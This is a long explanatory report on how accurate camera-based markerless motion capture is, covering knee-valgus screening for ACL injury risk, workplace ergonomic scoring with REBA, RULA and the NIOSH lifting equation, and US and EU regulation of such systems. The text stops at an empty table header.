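Video and marker-based measurements agree fairly well in the side view. Yoma and colleagues found that they differed by less than 5 degrees for knee bending in landings. *Accuracy and Validity of 3D Markerless Motion Capture Compared to Marker-Based Systems*, a 2026 review of 11 jumping and landing studies with 298 healthy participants, reports that one program, DeepLabCut, had errors of 2 to 3.2 degrees at the hip, knee and ankle in a vertical jump.

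Results for valgus range from good to useless. In one study by Asaeda and colleagues, included in the 2026 review, MediaPipe underestimated valgus in single-leg landings by an average of 19 degrees, with limits of agreement from 26 to 13 degrees too low. In another, by Mauntel and colleagues, the Kinect's agreement with markers at the moment of landing was 0.21 for the right knee and minus 0.19 for the left, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A negative value means the two systems' readings of the same person differed more than people differed from one another. But two other Kinect studies found agreement of 0.84 to 0.95 for valgus or the distance between the knees.

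The review rates OpenCap among the more accurate systems for landings, but its standard skeleton cannot show valgus at all.

Much of MediaPipe's error was a constant offset. When Asaeda and colleagues looked only at how far the knee moved inward after the foot touched the ground, the average difference between MediaPipe and marker-based capture was 0.2 degrees, with limits of agreement of about 3 degrees either way. A clinic could perhaps use MediaPipe to measure this change, but not to compare the angle itself with a fixed cut-off.

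Video has been tested less on single-leg landings, which are closer to how many injuries happen than two-legged landings are. Yoma and colleagues cite a study that found a correlation of only 0.26 between video and marker measurements of knee abduction in a single-leg hop, but it had three participants. They found no study that checked how accurately video measures sideways trunk lean on landing, which is also linked to ACL injury. A camera that records 30 frames per second also captures only one or two frames in the 50 milliseconds when most ACL tears occur.

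### Does the angle predict injury?

The case for screening rests largely on a study by Hewett and colleagues. They used markers, eight infrared cameras and two force plates to test 205 teenage girls who played football, basketball or volleyball. Each girl did three trials, dropping from a 31 cm box and then jumping as high as she could. Nine girls tore an ACL over the next 13 months.

At landing, the knees that later tore were turned inward 8.4 degrees more than the uninjured knees. The knee abduction moment, the turning force that pushes the knee inward, averaged 45 newton-metres in the injured knees and 18 in the others. Predictions based on this moment were correct for 78% of the injuries (seven of nine) and 73% of the uninjured.

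The 78% is very uncertain because it is based on only nine injuries, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 97%. The researchers also calculated these rates in the same girls they had used to find the pattern, which tends to make a test look better than it is. The moment is a turning force, so a camera alone cannot measure it directly. A camera could measure the angle, but in one Kinect study cited by Yoma and colleagues, the standard error for knee abduction in this jump was 3.6 degrees. That makes the minimal detectable change about 10 degrees, which is more than the difference between the injured and uninjured girls.

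Krosshaug and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger group of 710 elite female Norwegian football and handball players, 42 of whom later tore an ACL without a direct blow. They chose five measurements in advance to reduce the risk of finding a pattern by chance. The table gives the averages for three of them. Each odds ratio compares the odds of injury for players whose measurements differ by one standard deviation, a typical difference between players. A ratio of 1 means no association with injury.

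| Measurement | Later injured | Not injured | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valgus angle at landing | −2.2 degrees | −1.8 degrees | 1.00 (0.69–1.45) |
| Knee abduction moment | 22.0 newton-metres | 20.7 newton-metres | 1.18 (0.87–1.60) |
| Inward movement of the knee after landing | 2.7 cm | 2.2 cm | 1.40 (1.12–1.74) |

Only the inward movement of the knee was clearly associated with injury, and the association was not statistically significant among players who had never torn an ACL. The movement also did not separate injured from uninjured players well. In a random pair of one injured and one uninjured player, the injured player would have the larger movement about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

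Cronström and colleagues combined the results of earlier prospective studies, including both of these. The average difference in landing angle between 66 injured and 1,369 uninjured people or knees was 1.7 degrees, and the confidence interval included zero. None of the other measures of inward knee movement or force predicted injury either. The interval for the angle extends to 4.5 degrees, so a modest effect remains possible.

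### Why the studies disagree

*Biomechanical features of drop vertical jump are different among various sporting activities* notes that nobody has explained the conflict between the two main studies, and that their athletes played different sports. The athletes also averaged 16 years old in the American study and 21 in the Norwegian one, so valgus might predict injury only in younger, less trained athletes. But *First-time anterior cruciate ligament injury in adolescent female elite athletes* followed 90 players with an average age of 17, and the sideways knee angle at first contact averaged 1 degree both in the nine who later tore an ACL and in the others.

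Preventive training is another possible explanation. About 38% of the Norwegian players said they did such training, which may have eliminated the most extreme landings. Cronström and colleagues suggest that valgus could be dangerous only beyond a threshold that few athletes in the later studies reached. But they add that ACL injuries do not seem to have become rarer as this training spread.

The drop jump may also be too easy. Krosshaug and colleagues cite research in which handball players' knee abduction moment was five times higher during sharp changes of direction than during drop jumps, and the two measurements were unrelated. Numata and colleagues did find a difference in single-leg landings, where the knee moved inward by up to 8.3 cm in 27 players who later tore an ACL and 5.1 cm in 27 who did not. Sigurðsson, Pétursdóttir and Briem (2024), in *The early peak knee abduction moment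 waveform is a novel risk factor*, analysed 84 athletes changing direction and report that a peak in the moment within the first tenth of a second predicted ACL injury. If such results are confirmed in larger groups, the useful measurement may be a brief force rather than an angle visible on camera.

### Bahr's case against screening

Bahr (2016), in *Why screening tests to predict injury do not work*, argues that a screening test must be validated in three stages. First, researchers must show that the measurement is linked to injury. Second, they must set a cut-off and show that it identifies athletes at high risk in new groups. Third, they must show in a randomised trial that screening athletes and training those at high risk works better than training everyone. He found no sports injury test that had passed the second stage.

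The main difficulty in predicting injury is that injured and uninjured athletes have many of the same scores, because strength, balance and knee control vary gradually from person to person. Using data from Hewett and colleagues, Bahr shows that a strict cut-off predicts four of the nine injuries and a lenient one predicts eight, but only 7 to 14% of positive results are correct. Even a strong risk factor can miss many of the people who get injured. In an Icelandic football study he cites, an earlier hamstring injury raised the odds of a new one more than sevenfold, yet nine of the 19 injured players had no earlier hamstring injury.

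He therefore favours training the whole team, since the exercises are cheap and safe and may improve performance. The 2026 landing review cites an estimate that training all athletes would reduce the share who injure an ACL each season from about 3% to 1.1%. The next table applies that reduction to 1,000 athletes. It assumes that training works equally well for everyone and that each test wrongly flags 27% of uninjured athletes.

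| Who gets the training | Athletes trained | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 19 |
| Those flagged, if the test catches 78% of injuries | 285 | 15 |
| Those flagged, if the test catches 40% of injuries | 274 | 8 |
| A random 27% of athletes | 270 | 5 |

If the 2005 results held in new athletes, screening would prevent most of the injuries that training everyone would prevent, with less than a third of the training, which would appeal to a club with little time. In the third row, which is roughly what the Norwegian results imply, the club would fail to prevent more than half of those injuries.

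Hewett, in *Response to* (2016), objected that Bahr had himself praised screening in several earlier publications. The objection is fair, but Bahr's consistency has no bearing on the test's accuracy. *The preparticipation evaluation of the young athlete* accepts that drop-jump tests cannot accurately predict injury, but argues that they may still be worthwhile because they are simple and the training that follows a positive result has general benefits. The same reasoning supports giving everyone the training without testing them, unless a test result persuades people to do exercises they would otherwise skip.

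Screening might help by directing prevention training to the athletes most likely to benefit. The 2026 review notes that few teams keep up prevention programmes, partly because they take time away from practice. It also cites research by Myer and colleagues in which athletes with a high knee abduction moment benefited more from training than those with a low one. A trial could show whether screening improves uptake enough to make up for the athletes it misses.

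A history of ACL injury already identifies athletes as high risk, as Krosshaug and colleagues point out, so they should all get preventive training. But it cannot show when a particular knee is ready for a return to sport after surgery. Among the previously injured players, inward knee movement averaged 3.2 cm in those who tore an ACL again and 2.1 cm in the others. The difference is promising, but it rests on 12 injuries, and the researchers tested the players before the season rather than when they returned from surgery.

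### An accurate angle can still be a poor predictor

Krosshaug and colleagues used markers and force plates, so better cameras alone would not have made their injury predictions accurate. Less accurate cameras would probably have made them worse, because the injured and uninjured players differed by 0.5 cm in inward knee movement, and pose estimation programs can misplace the hip by 3 cm or more.

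A measurement may also become less predictive over time. When the researchers retested 107 players one to four years later, the knee abduction moment had a consistency of only 0.25, where 1 would mean the differences between players had stayed the same. The injuries happened an average of 1.5 years after the first test, by which time some players may have been landing quite differently.

An inaccurate angle could still predict injury. If a camera read 19 degrees too low for every athlete, their ranking would still be correct, and a cut-off lowered by 19 degrees would work as well as one based on markers. A company that sells a valgus score as a measure of injury risk needs to show that the score predicts injuries in new athletes, using its own camera and cut-off. If it also reports the angle in degrees, it needs to show that the angle is correct.

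## Do camera systems rate workplace injury risk correctly?

Camera systems usually give the right risk category for a simple lift straight ahead. They are less reliable when workers turn or walk, and in one test a commercial product made lifting look safer than it was. No one yet knows whether rating jobs by camera prevents injuries.

Employers use camera systems mainly to prevent musculoskeletal disorders, such as back pain from heavy or awkward work. These disorders make up about 30 to 40% of occupational injuries worldwide, according to *Concurrent validity of markerless motion capture for occupational lifting* (Zhang, Nieuwenhuys and colleagues, 2026). Traditionally, an ergonomist (a specialist in fitting jobs to people) watches people work and scores the job's risk with a standard method. Camera systems apply the same methods but measure postures and distances from video.

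### From a posture to a RULA or REBA score

Two of the most common methods for rating workplace injury risk are RULA (Rapid Upper Limb Assessment) and REBA (Rapid Entire Body Assessment). Both turn joint angles into points and combine the points using printed tables.

In RULA, one table scores the arms and wrists and another scores the neck, trunk and legs. The assessor then adds points for force and for postures that the worker holds for more than a minute or repeats more than four times a minute (The Ergonomics Center, *RULA Quick Reference Tables*, 2020). A third table gives a final score from 1 to 7. A score of 1 or 2 means the posture is acceptable unless the worker holds it for long periods, and a 7 means changes are needed immediately.

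REBA works similarly but also adds points for a poor grip. On USF Health's *REBA Employee Assessment Worksheet*, a final score of 1 means negligible risk, 2 or 3 low, 4 to 7 medium, 8 to 10 high, and 11 or more very high.

REBA scores forward bending of the trunk in steps. A bend of up to 20 degrees gets 2 points, according to ErgoPlus' *REBA* guide, and a bend beyond 60 degrees gets 4, according to *Human-Augmented Reality Interaction in Rebar Inspection* (2026). A bend between 20 and 60 degrees gets 3. If a camera system reads a 22-degree bend as 18 degrees, the trunk score drops from 3 to 2.

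The next table shows how this error carries through the REBA worksheet for a worker holding a 13 kg box with a bent neck (neck score 2) and both feet on the floor (leg score 1). The combined score for the arms, wrists and grip is 5.

| | True bend, 22 degrees | Camera reading, 18 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Trunk score | 3 | 2 |
| Trunk, neck and legs combined | 4 | 3 |
| After adding 2 points for the load | 6 | 5 |
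| Final score, including the arms | 8 | 6 |
| Risk category | High | Medium |

An error of 4 degrees has moved the job down a category. If the neck score were 1, the same error would make no difference, because the combined score for the trunk, neck and legs would be 2 with either reading. Even a large error can leave the score unchanged. For example, a bend of 55 degrees that the camera reads as 25 still gets 3 points.

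The score also depends on which angle the software measures. *Human-Augmented Reality Interaction in Rebar Inspection* points out that the overall lean of the trunk differs from clinical measures, which compare the trunk with the pelvis. If a worker leans forward by 30 degrees and half of that comes from tipping the pelvis, the overall lean is 30 degrees, which gives a trunk score of 3, while the clinical angle is 15 degrees, which gives a score of 2.

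### The NIOSH lifting equation

The revised lifting equation from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) produces a weight limit instead of a posture score. Waters, Putz-Anderson and Garg (2021), in *Applications Manual for the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation*, define this limit as the weight that nearly all healthy workers could lift for up to about eight hours without a higher risk of low back pain from lifting. It starts at 23 kg, and six multipliers reduce it when conditions are less than ideal:

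weight limit = 23 kg × HM × VM × DM × AM × FM × CM

| Multiplier | What it depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| HM, horizontal | H, the horizontal distance from the ankles to the hands, in cm | 25 / H |
| VM, vertical | V, the height of the hands above the floor, in cm | 1 − 0.003 × (difference between V and 75) |
| DM, distance | D, how far the load moves up or down, in cm | 0.82 + 4.5 / D |
| AM, asymmetry | A, how far the load is to one side of the body, in degrees | 1 − 0.0032 × A |
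| FM, frequency | How often and for how long the worker lifts | From a table |
| CM, coupling | How good the grip is | From a table |

The Lifting Index is the weight of the load divided by this limit, and an index above 1 signals raised risk.

Suppose a worker occasionally lifts a 13 kg box with good handles from 75 cm to 100 cm above the floor, without twisting and with the hands 50 cm in front of the ankles. All the other multipliers are 1, so the weight limit is 23 × 25/50 = 11.5 kg and the Lifting Index is 13/11.5 = 1.13. If the camera measures the horizontal distance as 40 cm, the limit becomes 14.4 kg and the index 0.90. An employer who investigates only jobs with an index above 1 would leave this one unchanged.

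The horizontal distance, or reach, affects the limit more than the other measurements do. In this example, the 10 cm error in reach raises the limit by 25%. A 10 cm error in the height of the hands would change it by only 3%, as would a 10-degree error in the asymmetry angle.

Reach is also hard to measure with pose estimation. The equation defines reach as extending to the large middle knuckle, but the COCO keypoints for the arm end at the wrist. Software that used the wrist would underestimate reach by several centimetres whenever the hands pointed forward. A single camera also cannot measure size without an object of known size in the picture.

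In *Vision-Language Models for Ergonomic Assessment of Manual Lifting Tasks*, Rajabi, Ojelade and colleagues (2026) tried to solve both problems with software that finds objects from written descriptions, such as "hand", "shoe" and "wooden box". They also gave it the box's dimensions for scale. In tests on 32 healthy young adults lifting boxes straight ahead, the best version, which used several cameras and traced each object's outline, had an average error of 6 to 8 cm for reach and 5 to 8 cm for height.

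That is still too much for a job close to the limit. If the reach in the example were measured 7 cm too short, the calculated limit would be 13.4 kg and the index 0.97, so the job would pass. Another research system, in *Toward Full Automation of the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation*, was wrong by an average of 2.72 kg across 40 lifts, which would be almost a quarter of a true limit of 11.5 kg.

### Why two tests of commercial software disagree

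Two studies of commercial software that calculates the NIOSH weight limit from video reached different conclusions. Jamshid Nezhad Zahabi, Kim and colleagues at Virginia Tech found that one system set the limits too high and the Lifting Index too low, mainly because it misjudged the position of the hands (*Evaluating the Accuracy of AI-Powered Ergonomic Assessments*, 2025). Larson, Friedel and colleagues at the University of Waterloo found that limits from the Inseer system were within 1 kg of the reference from most camera angles (*Concurrent validity of automated computer vision-based ergonomic risk assessments*, 2025).

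| | Virginia Tech | Waterloo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 40 |
| Movement | Lifting tasks | One lift from floor to shoulder height, fast and slow |
| Cameras | Three, including a moving one | Eight around the participant, each tested separately |
| Reference | Marker-based motion capture | Theia3D, using all eight cameras |
| Weight limits | Too high | Less than 1 kg from the reference |

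The reference system could explain some of the contrast. Unlike markers, Theia3D may misplace the hands in the same direction as Inseer, which would hide part of Inseer's error.

Some of Inseer's errors may also have cancelled out. Larson and colleagues found that it underestimated the hand locations, which raises the limit if the measured reach is too short. It also overestimated the asymmetry angle and the vertical travel distance, which lowers the limit. Suppose it measured a 45 cm reach as 42 cm and a straight lift as 15 degrees to one side. The first error would raise the limit by 7% and the second would lower it by 5%, leaving it only 2% too high. In a different lift, the errors might not cancel out as closely. Larson and colleagues say they need to test lifts with a wider range of starting and finishing points.

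A difference of just under 1 kg in the weight limit can also move the Lifting Index from above 1 to below 1. If a worker lifts a box from 10 cm above the floor to 140 cm, with a reach of 45 cm, the limit is only 8.8 kg even when the other multipliers are 1. A 9.3 kg box then has a Lifting Index of 1.06. If the software set the limit 0.9 kg too high, the index would be 0.96.

The two teams may also have tested different software. The Virginia Tech result is reason for caution about at least one product, and the Waterloo result shows that a product can produce measurements close to Theia3D's in a controlled lift. Neither result is good evidence of how other products would perform, or how any product would perform in a more complicated job.

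A broader review, *Measurement Error of Markerless Motion Capture Systems* (Unsihuay, Clavo and Palucci Vieira, 2026), found strong evidence that marker-free capture is valid for lifting. It covered 15 studies of people handling objects, with a median of 21 participants. For walking with a load, squatting and reaching, the evidence was limited, moderate or conflicting. The review assessed how well the systems measure movement, so its finding on lifting does not extend to weight limits. It also found that the systems follow the pattern of a movement better than they measure its size, and the NIOSH equation depends on distances such as reach.

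### Lifting with a turn or a walk

Zhang and colleagues tested whether errors in joint angles change the REBA category. Twenty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 lifted a 10 kg box from the floor to a table while OpenCap, MediaPipe and a marker-based system recorded them. OpenCap used three phones and tablets, and MediaPipe used one. The table was straight ahead, to the right, or to the right and about 1.5 metres' walk away.

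The next table shows how often each system gave the same risk category as the markers.

| Lift | OpenCap | MediaPipe |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 100% | 100% |
| With a turn | 72% | 78% |
| With a turn and a walk | 70% | 70% |

The camera systems put every straight lift in the same REBA risk category as the marker-based system did, even though their errors in forward trunk bending averaged 19 degrees for OpenCap and 10 for MediaPipe. Their REBA scores also differed from the marker-based ones by almost half a point on average. Everyone lifted the same box from the floor to the same table, so most of the straight lifts probably belonged in one category. A program that gave this category to every lift would have scored almost as well. To show that a system can tell safe jobs from dangerous ones, researchers would have to test it on both.

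Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement in the other lifts to errors in trunk rotation, which averaged 67 degrees for OpenCap and 59 for MediaPipe when participants turned and walked. These errors were about half of the range that the markers recorded, which implies a range of nearly 130 degrees. Nobody can twist the trunk that far relative to the pelvis, so the marker measurement probably included the turn of the whole body. Part of the error may therefore come from the camera and marker systems defining trunk rotation differently.

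The researchers also scored each lift at the moment of greatest forward bend, but participants turned only after standing up, so the scores may show little about how well the systems rate twisting. For MediaPipe, they moved the camera from the side to about 45 degrees for the turning lifts, which could also have reduced agreement.

The researchers excluded 43 of the 180 recordings (24%) because at least one camera system failed badly. They kept 83% of the straight lifts but only 65% of the lifts that included a turn and a walk. After such a failure, an employer would have to film the lift again or go without a rating. Zhang and colleagues recommend OpenCap and MediaPipe for a first check of straight lifts, and a more advanced system or markers when a definitive rating is needed.

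### In the factory

Laboratory tests avoid many of the problems of a real workplace, such as poor light and machinery in front of the worker. *Validation of computer vision-based ergonomic risk assessment tools for real manufacturing environments* (Agostinelli, Generosi and colleagues, 2024) reports the accuracy of earlier systems, calculated from published results. In laboratory tests that reported exact scores, the software gave the right score 80 to 89% of the time. In two tests in real environments, it gave the right score only 45% and 60% of the time, although it put 64% and 80% of the postures in the right risk category. These two tests covered only 11 and 5 postures, so the percentages are very uncertain. A test on five videos from a construction site found perfect agreement.

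Software can be much better at putting postures in the right risk category than at giving them the right score. In one test of woodworking postures, the software got 86% of the categories right but only 29% of the scores. A supplier that advertises only the category figure would make its measurements look much more accurate than they are.

Agostinelli and colleagues then compared one camera system with manual assessments on working production lines. The system's accuracy varied with the surroundings and the layout of the workstation. They concluded that such systems are not ready to replace an expert in certifying a job's risk for a company, but could be useful for continuous monitoring. There has been even less testing on construction sites. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (2026) notes that researchers have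 validated posture scoring mainly in laboratories, so its performance on outdoor footage with partly hidden workers is unclear.

Car assembly involves much finer movements than lifting boxes. *Evaluating the accuracy and feasibility of a commercial AI-powered ergonomic assessment system* (2026) compared a commercial system with 3D motion capture in ten people, using three camera positions. The system made substantial errors in risk estimates and in joint angles, especially at the left elbow and both wrists, and its results varied with camera position. Wrist errors matter because RULA and REBA both score the wrist. A tool or part can also easily block the camera's view of the hand.

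The researchers also interviewed ten ergonomics professionals who had used the system on assembly tasks. They found it easy to use and liked its visual output, but doubted its reliability in cluttered areas and for fine hand movements. A skeleton drawn clearly over the image of a worker could make the score seem more trustworthy than it is, particularly to a manager without ergonomics training.

### Where to put the camera

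A side view gives the best results in most of this research. In *Optimising computer vision-based ergonomic assessments* (2025), Murugan, Noh and colleagues tested four single-camera programs and found that average error was lowest from the side, for both still and moving postures. The Virginia Tech team also got its best results from the side, and its worst from the moving camera.

One reason is that when the camera is in front of the worker, the worker reaches along its line of sight, so the reach has to be measured as depth. If the camera is 30 degrees off a true side view and the software does not correct for this, a 50 cm reach appears to be 43 cm. In the lifting example, that error alone would lower the index from 1.13 to 0.98.

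Larson (2025), in *From Research to Practice*, gives more detailed advice from a Waterloo project in which 40 people did six simulated jobs, including stacking pallets, packaging and pushing a cart. Larson recommends placing the camera at right angles to the main movement and on the same side as the joint of interest, because the body hides the far arm. When the camera had a good view, the worker's speed made little difference. Larson warns that the method is "not as simple as 'point & shoot'" and that users need training. The findings are early and based on part of the data.

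In factories, it is often impossible to place a camera in the ideal position, side-on to the worker. A conveyor or shelf may block the view, and one camera cannot stay side-on to a worker who turns from a shelf to a pallet. *Privacy-Preserving Industrial Ergonomics* (2026) lists hidden body parts, unstable lighting and workers' concerns about privacy as frequent limits on camera scoring, and proposes radar instead.

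### Hidden hands and unseen forces

A large box can cover both hands, so the software has to estimate their position. Rajabi and colleagues point out that most pose estimation tracks only the body, without accounting for where it is relative to the load. Recognising the box as well could help, because its visible edges limit where the hands can be. Gloves may cause a similar problem by hiding the knuckles and changing the shape of the hand. The published summaries of the Virginia Tech, Waterloo and car assembly studies give no separate results for gloved hands.

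Video also cannot show how much a closed box weighs or how hard someone pushes a stiff lever. The user has to enter these forces, and leaving one out can matter more than a posture error. In the REBA example, the correct trunk bend of 22 degrees gives a score of 8 (high risk), but the score falls to 5 (medium risk) if nobody enters the 13 kg load. In the REBA test by Zhang and colleagues, every system used the same load and the lowest-risk settings for grip and repetition, so the results show only the effect of posture errors.

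Waters and colleagues say that the NIOSH equation does not apply to lifting with one hand, while kneeling or seated, or in a cramped space. It also does not cover fast lifts or unstable loads, such as half-filled containers of liquid. A camera system could still calculate a precise-looking index for such a lift, so someone has to check first whether the equation applies.

### Errors by body size

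None of these workplace studies is known to report errors by workers' body size. Zhang and colleagues do not, and their participants were mostly slim (the average BMI was 19.9 for the 12 women and 23.6 for the eight men), so the results may not hold for workers with obesity. The summaries of the Virginia Tech, Waterloo and car assembly studies do not report errors by body size either. Larson tested 20 men and 20 women, all healthy and able-bodied, but the early results combine the sexes.

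A worker's height could affect the weight limit if the software uses height to set the scale. If a system assumes that everyone is 1.75 m tall, it would measure a 50 cm reach as 46 cm for a worker who is 1.90 m tall and set the limit too high. For a worker who is 1.60 m tall, it would measure the same reach as 55 cm and set the limit too low. Entering each worker's real height would reduce this error, but the employer would have to collect more personal data.

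A larger abdomen can push the load further from the ankles, which lowers the true limit. Software therefore has to measure each person's reach rather than infer it from the size of the box.

### Compared with a human assessor

Ergonomists make mistakes too. CDC's *Computer Vision Development for Estimating Trunk Angles* warns that observation is subjective and can bias the interpretation of risk, which may lead employers to choose ineffective changes. *The accuracy of a 2D video-based lifting monitor* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) likewise says that the usefulness of the NIOSH equation depends on the analyst's judgement, experience and resources. Because scores change in steps, small disagreements between assessors can produce different scores. For example, if one assessor judges a trunk bend as 18 degrees and another as 23, their trunk scores differ.

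Zhang and colleagues suggest that camera systems may classify the risk of straight lifts more consistently than inexperienced observers, although a consistent system can repeat the same error in every factory that uses it. Their study did not include human assessors, so an ergonomist might do better or worse than the roughly 70% agreement found for lifts with a turn and a walk.

Comparing software with one ergonomist would not show whether its risk ratings are correct either because, as with the Parkinson's ratings, nobody could tell the software's errors from the ergonomist's. A fairer test would have several ergonomists and the software rate the same recordings, and would measure the true posture separately.

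The comparison also depends on what the assessor has to judge. Trunk bend is hard to estimate by eye, but anyone can measure reach with a tape if the worker pauses. When that is impossible and the hands are at least 25 cm above the floor, Waters and colleagues estimate reach in centimetres as 20 + W/2, where W is the depth of the box from front to back. For a box 60 cm deep, this gives 50 cm, so a camera reading of 40 cm would be a reason to measure again.

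Cameras have an advantage when a job changes throughout the day, because an ergonomist usually sees a short sample, while a camera can record a whole shift and show how often a worker bends. The CDC notes that current methods cannot measure risk over long periods. A company could use the camera to find the moments that deserve attention and have an ergonomist rate them.

### Does video feedback help?

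Some employers hope that showing workers their posture will improve it. *Using AI-Powered video feedback to improve ergonomics* (Espericueta Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten undergraduates doing a work task in a simulated office. Feedback started at different times for different participants, which makes it easier to distinguish its effect from gradual practice or chance. Participants kept their necks in a low-risk position more often when they received feedback.

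The study shows that feedback can change posture in a short task, but not whether the change lasts for months or prevents neck pain. Workers on an assembly line may also have less freedom to change their posture, for example if they have to bend to reach a part at knee height. A comparison with body-worn sensors gave preliminary support for the app's accuracy, but the app mainly had to assess the neck, which is easier to see in an office than on a crowded factory floor.

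### Do the scores predict injury?

The evidence is strongest for the NIOSH equation. According to the foreword to the 2021 edition of the manual by Waters and colleagues, later studies validated the Lifting Index as a measure of risk, and the index is valid and practical for assessing the risk of low back disorders in most two-handed lifting. The introduction, from the 1994 edition, still says the equation "has not been fully validated". The foreword is more recent, but it is NIOSH's assessment of its own method.

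This evidence applies to a camera system only if the system measures the distances correctly. If it reports a Lifting Index of 0.90 when the correct value is 1.13, the evidence for 0.90 does not apply. Even a correct index covers only part of the risk, since Waters and colleagues also list vibration, long periods of sitting and psychosocial factors among the possible causes of back pain.

Ergoweb, an ergonomics company, warns that RULA, a posture score, may underestimate the risk of jobs involving force, repetition or long duration. It may overestimate the risk if the assessor scores only the most extreme posture, especially a brief one. Software that searches a long video for the worst frame could overestimate risk more often than a person would, because it may pick a posture that lasted a fraction of a second or a frame in which the tracking failed.

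In *A scoping review on emerging technologies and automation of musculoskeletal ergonomic assessments*, Iyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 84 studies and concluded that automation improves data collection and analysis, but that epidemiological studies are still needed to confirm a direct effect on musculoskeletal disorders. Such a study could follow similar workplaces with and without camera assessments for several years and compare injuries. It would also have to record what the employers changed, because assessments can prevent injuries only if someone acts on the results.

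### Redesigning a job or judging a worker

When an employer uses the scores to improve a job, many errors do little harm. Moving a heavy box closer to the worker reduces the strain whether the Lifting Index was 1.0 or 1.2. A camera with a constant error can also show whether a change helped. Suppose it always reads reach 10 cm too short, and the employer reduces the true reach in the lifting example from 50 to 35 cm. The true index falls from 1.13 to 0.79, and the camera's from 0.90 to 0.57. The camera correctly shows an improvement but overstates the percentage drop.

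The greater danger is that the employer never changes the job because the first score was below 1. A false alarm may waste money on an unnecessary lifting table, but it rarely hurts anyone. Employers can reduce the risk of missing a dangerous job by checking jobs near the cut-off with a tape measure, and by acting on workers' reports of pain even when the score is low.

Using the scores to judge individual workers is much harder to justify, because a REBA score reflects the workstation as well as the person. A tall worker at a low bench has to bend further than a short colleague and gets a worse score for the same work. The solution is to raise the bench, since warning the worker about bad posture would leave the cause in place.

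Measurement errors can also add up to an unfair safety record. Suppose two workers each bend by 15 degrees in every one of 1,000 lifts, and their employer counts any bend above 20 degrees as unsafe. The system's random error has a standard deviation of 3 degrees. If the system has no bias for the first worker, it will wrongly count about 48 unsafe bends. If it reads 5 degrees too high for people with the second worker's build, it will wrongly count about 500. A manager comparing the totals would think the second worker was much less careful, although both moved in the same way.

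The NIOSH limit is also poorly suited to deciding who is fit for a job. It describes a lift that nearly all healthy workers could do, so an index below 1 does not show that the lift is safe for someone with an injured back, and an index above 1 does not show that a particular strong worker will be hurt. Determining whether an individual can do a job safely requires a medical or functional assessment of that person. Employment and data protection law may also limit how an employer uses the recordings.

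## What do regulators require before these systems are used?

The evidence a maker must provide depends mainly on what it says the product is for. A maker can sell a camera system as a fitness aid without any official check, but may need an independent review before selling the same system to a European hospital as a diagnostic aid. None of the main US or EU rules sets a maximum error in degrees.

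Regulators call the declared purpose the intended use (in EU law, the intended purpose). They judge it from the label, instructions and advertising. Suppose a company makes a tablet app that films people and reports their joint angles. The table shows which requirements would apply under four different labels.

| Sold as | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness aid | No FDA review if the claims stay within fitness | Not a medical device; general consumer law applies |
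| Measuring tool for clinicians | Medical device, but usually no FDA review before sale if it is prescription-only | Medical device, usually checked by an independent body; high-risk AI from August 2028 |
| Diagnostic aid | Medical device, normally with FDA review before sale | As above, with stricter checks if it guides surgery |
| Workplace risk scorer | Usually no product review; the employer's legal duties apply | High-risk AI from December 2027 if it monitors or evaluates workers |

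### Fitness claims

US law does not treat software as a medical device if its purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease or condition. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains how the agency applies this exclusion. An app that tracks exercise could qualify while claiming to improve strength, coordination or general mobility, but not if it claimed to treat muscle atrophy or restore a function lost to disease.

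An app loses the exemption if it uses certain wording, including diagnostic thresholds, treatment guidance and claims of "clinical accuracy", whatever its software does. The app may suggest that a user see a health professional, but it may not name a condition or describe a reading as abnormal.

Injury-risk scores are harder to classify. The guidance lets wellness products mention chronic diseases, such as type 2 diabetes, if experts generally accept that a healthy lifestyle helps. A torn knee ligament is not a chronic disease, so the guidance probably doesn't cover a score marketed as predicting one. The EU's legal definition of a medical device includes predicting and preventing disease, but for injuries it lists only diagnosis, monitoring, treatment, alleviation and compensation. A company could therefore argue that a score predicting knee injuries in healthy athletes is not a medical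 device.

It is also unclear whether the app may show exact angles, because the FDA's guidance does not mention joint angles. According to the FDA, wellness products that estimate physiological values, such as blood pressure, should not display figures that mimic clinical ones unless they have been validated, though the maker's own tests can be enough. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), finds that the new policy leaves several ambiguities.

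The FDA notes that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. It also does not intend to check whether makers of low-risk wellness products report problems, so a fitness app's errors are unlikely to appear in its database. The Federal Trade Commission and consumer authorities in the EU can act against misleading advertising, but usually only once the product is on sale.

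### Measuring tools for US clinics

The FDA regulates motion measurement systems under its rule for "measuring exercise equipment", which was written for exercise bicycles and treadmills with instruments attached. For example, the FDA's 2004 record *CODA CX1 Motion Analysis System* places that system under that rule, with the product code for interactive rehabilitation devices. These are class II devices, the middle of three risk classes.

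To sell a class II device, a company normally has to send the FDA a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the company must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the older one. The company does not have to show that either device improves patients' health.

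However, most new measuring tools for clinicians can probably skip this step. FindLaw's *Measuring exercise equipment* reproduces the current rule, which exempts interactive rehabilitation devices from premarket notification if they are for prescription use only, meaning a licensed professional must use or order them. The exemption does not cover a new medical purpose or a fundamentally different technology, but marker-free systems for rehabilitation are already on the market. *FDA Product Code LXJ*, an unofficial database page, lists 27 clearances for this type of device, the last in October 2019. CustomsMobile's *21 CFR 890.5360* shows that the FDA amended the rule in December 2019 and July 2020, so the exemption probably explains why the clearances stopped.

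A maker of an exempt device still has to register with the FDA, follow its quality rules and report serious incidents. But it can start selling the device without showing the FDA any accuracy data. The exemption would not apply if the company sold the app directly to patients, without a prescription, for rehabilitation at home.

### Who took part in the clearance tests?

In older clearances, the comparison could involve little evidence, according to their summaries. The next table covers three systems that can work without markers and draws on FDA records republished by the consultancy Innolitics.

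| System | Intended use | People tested |
|---|---|---|
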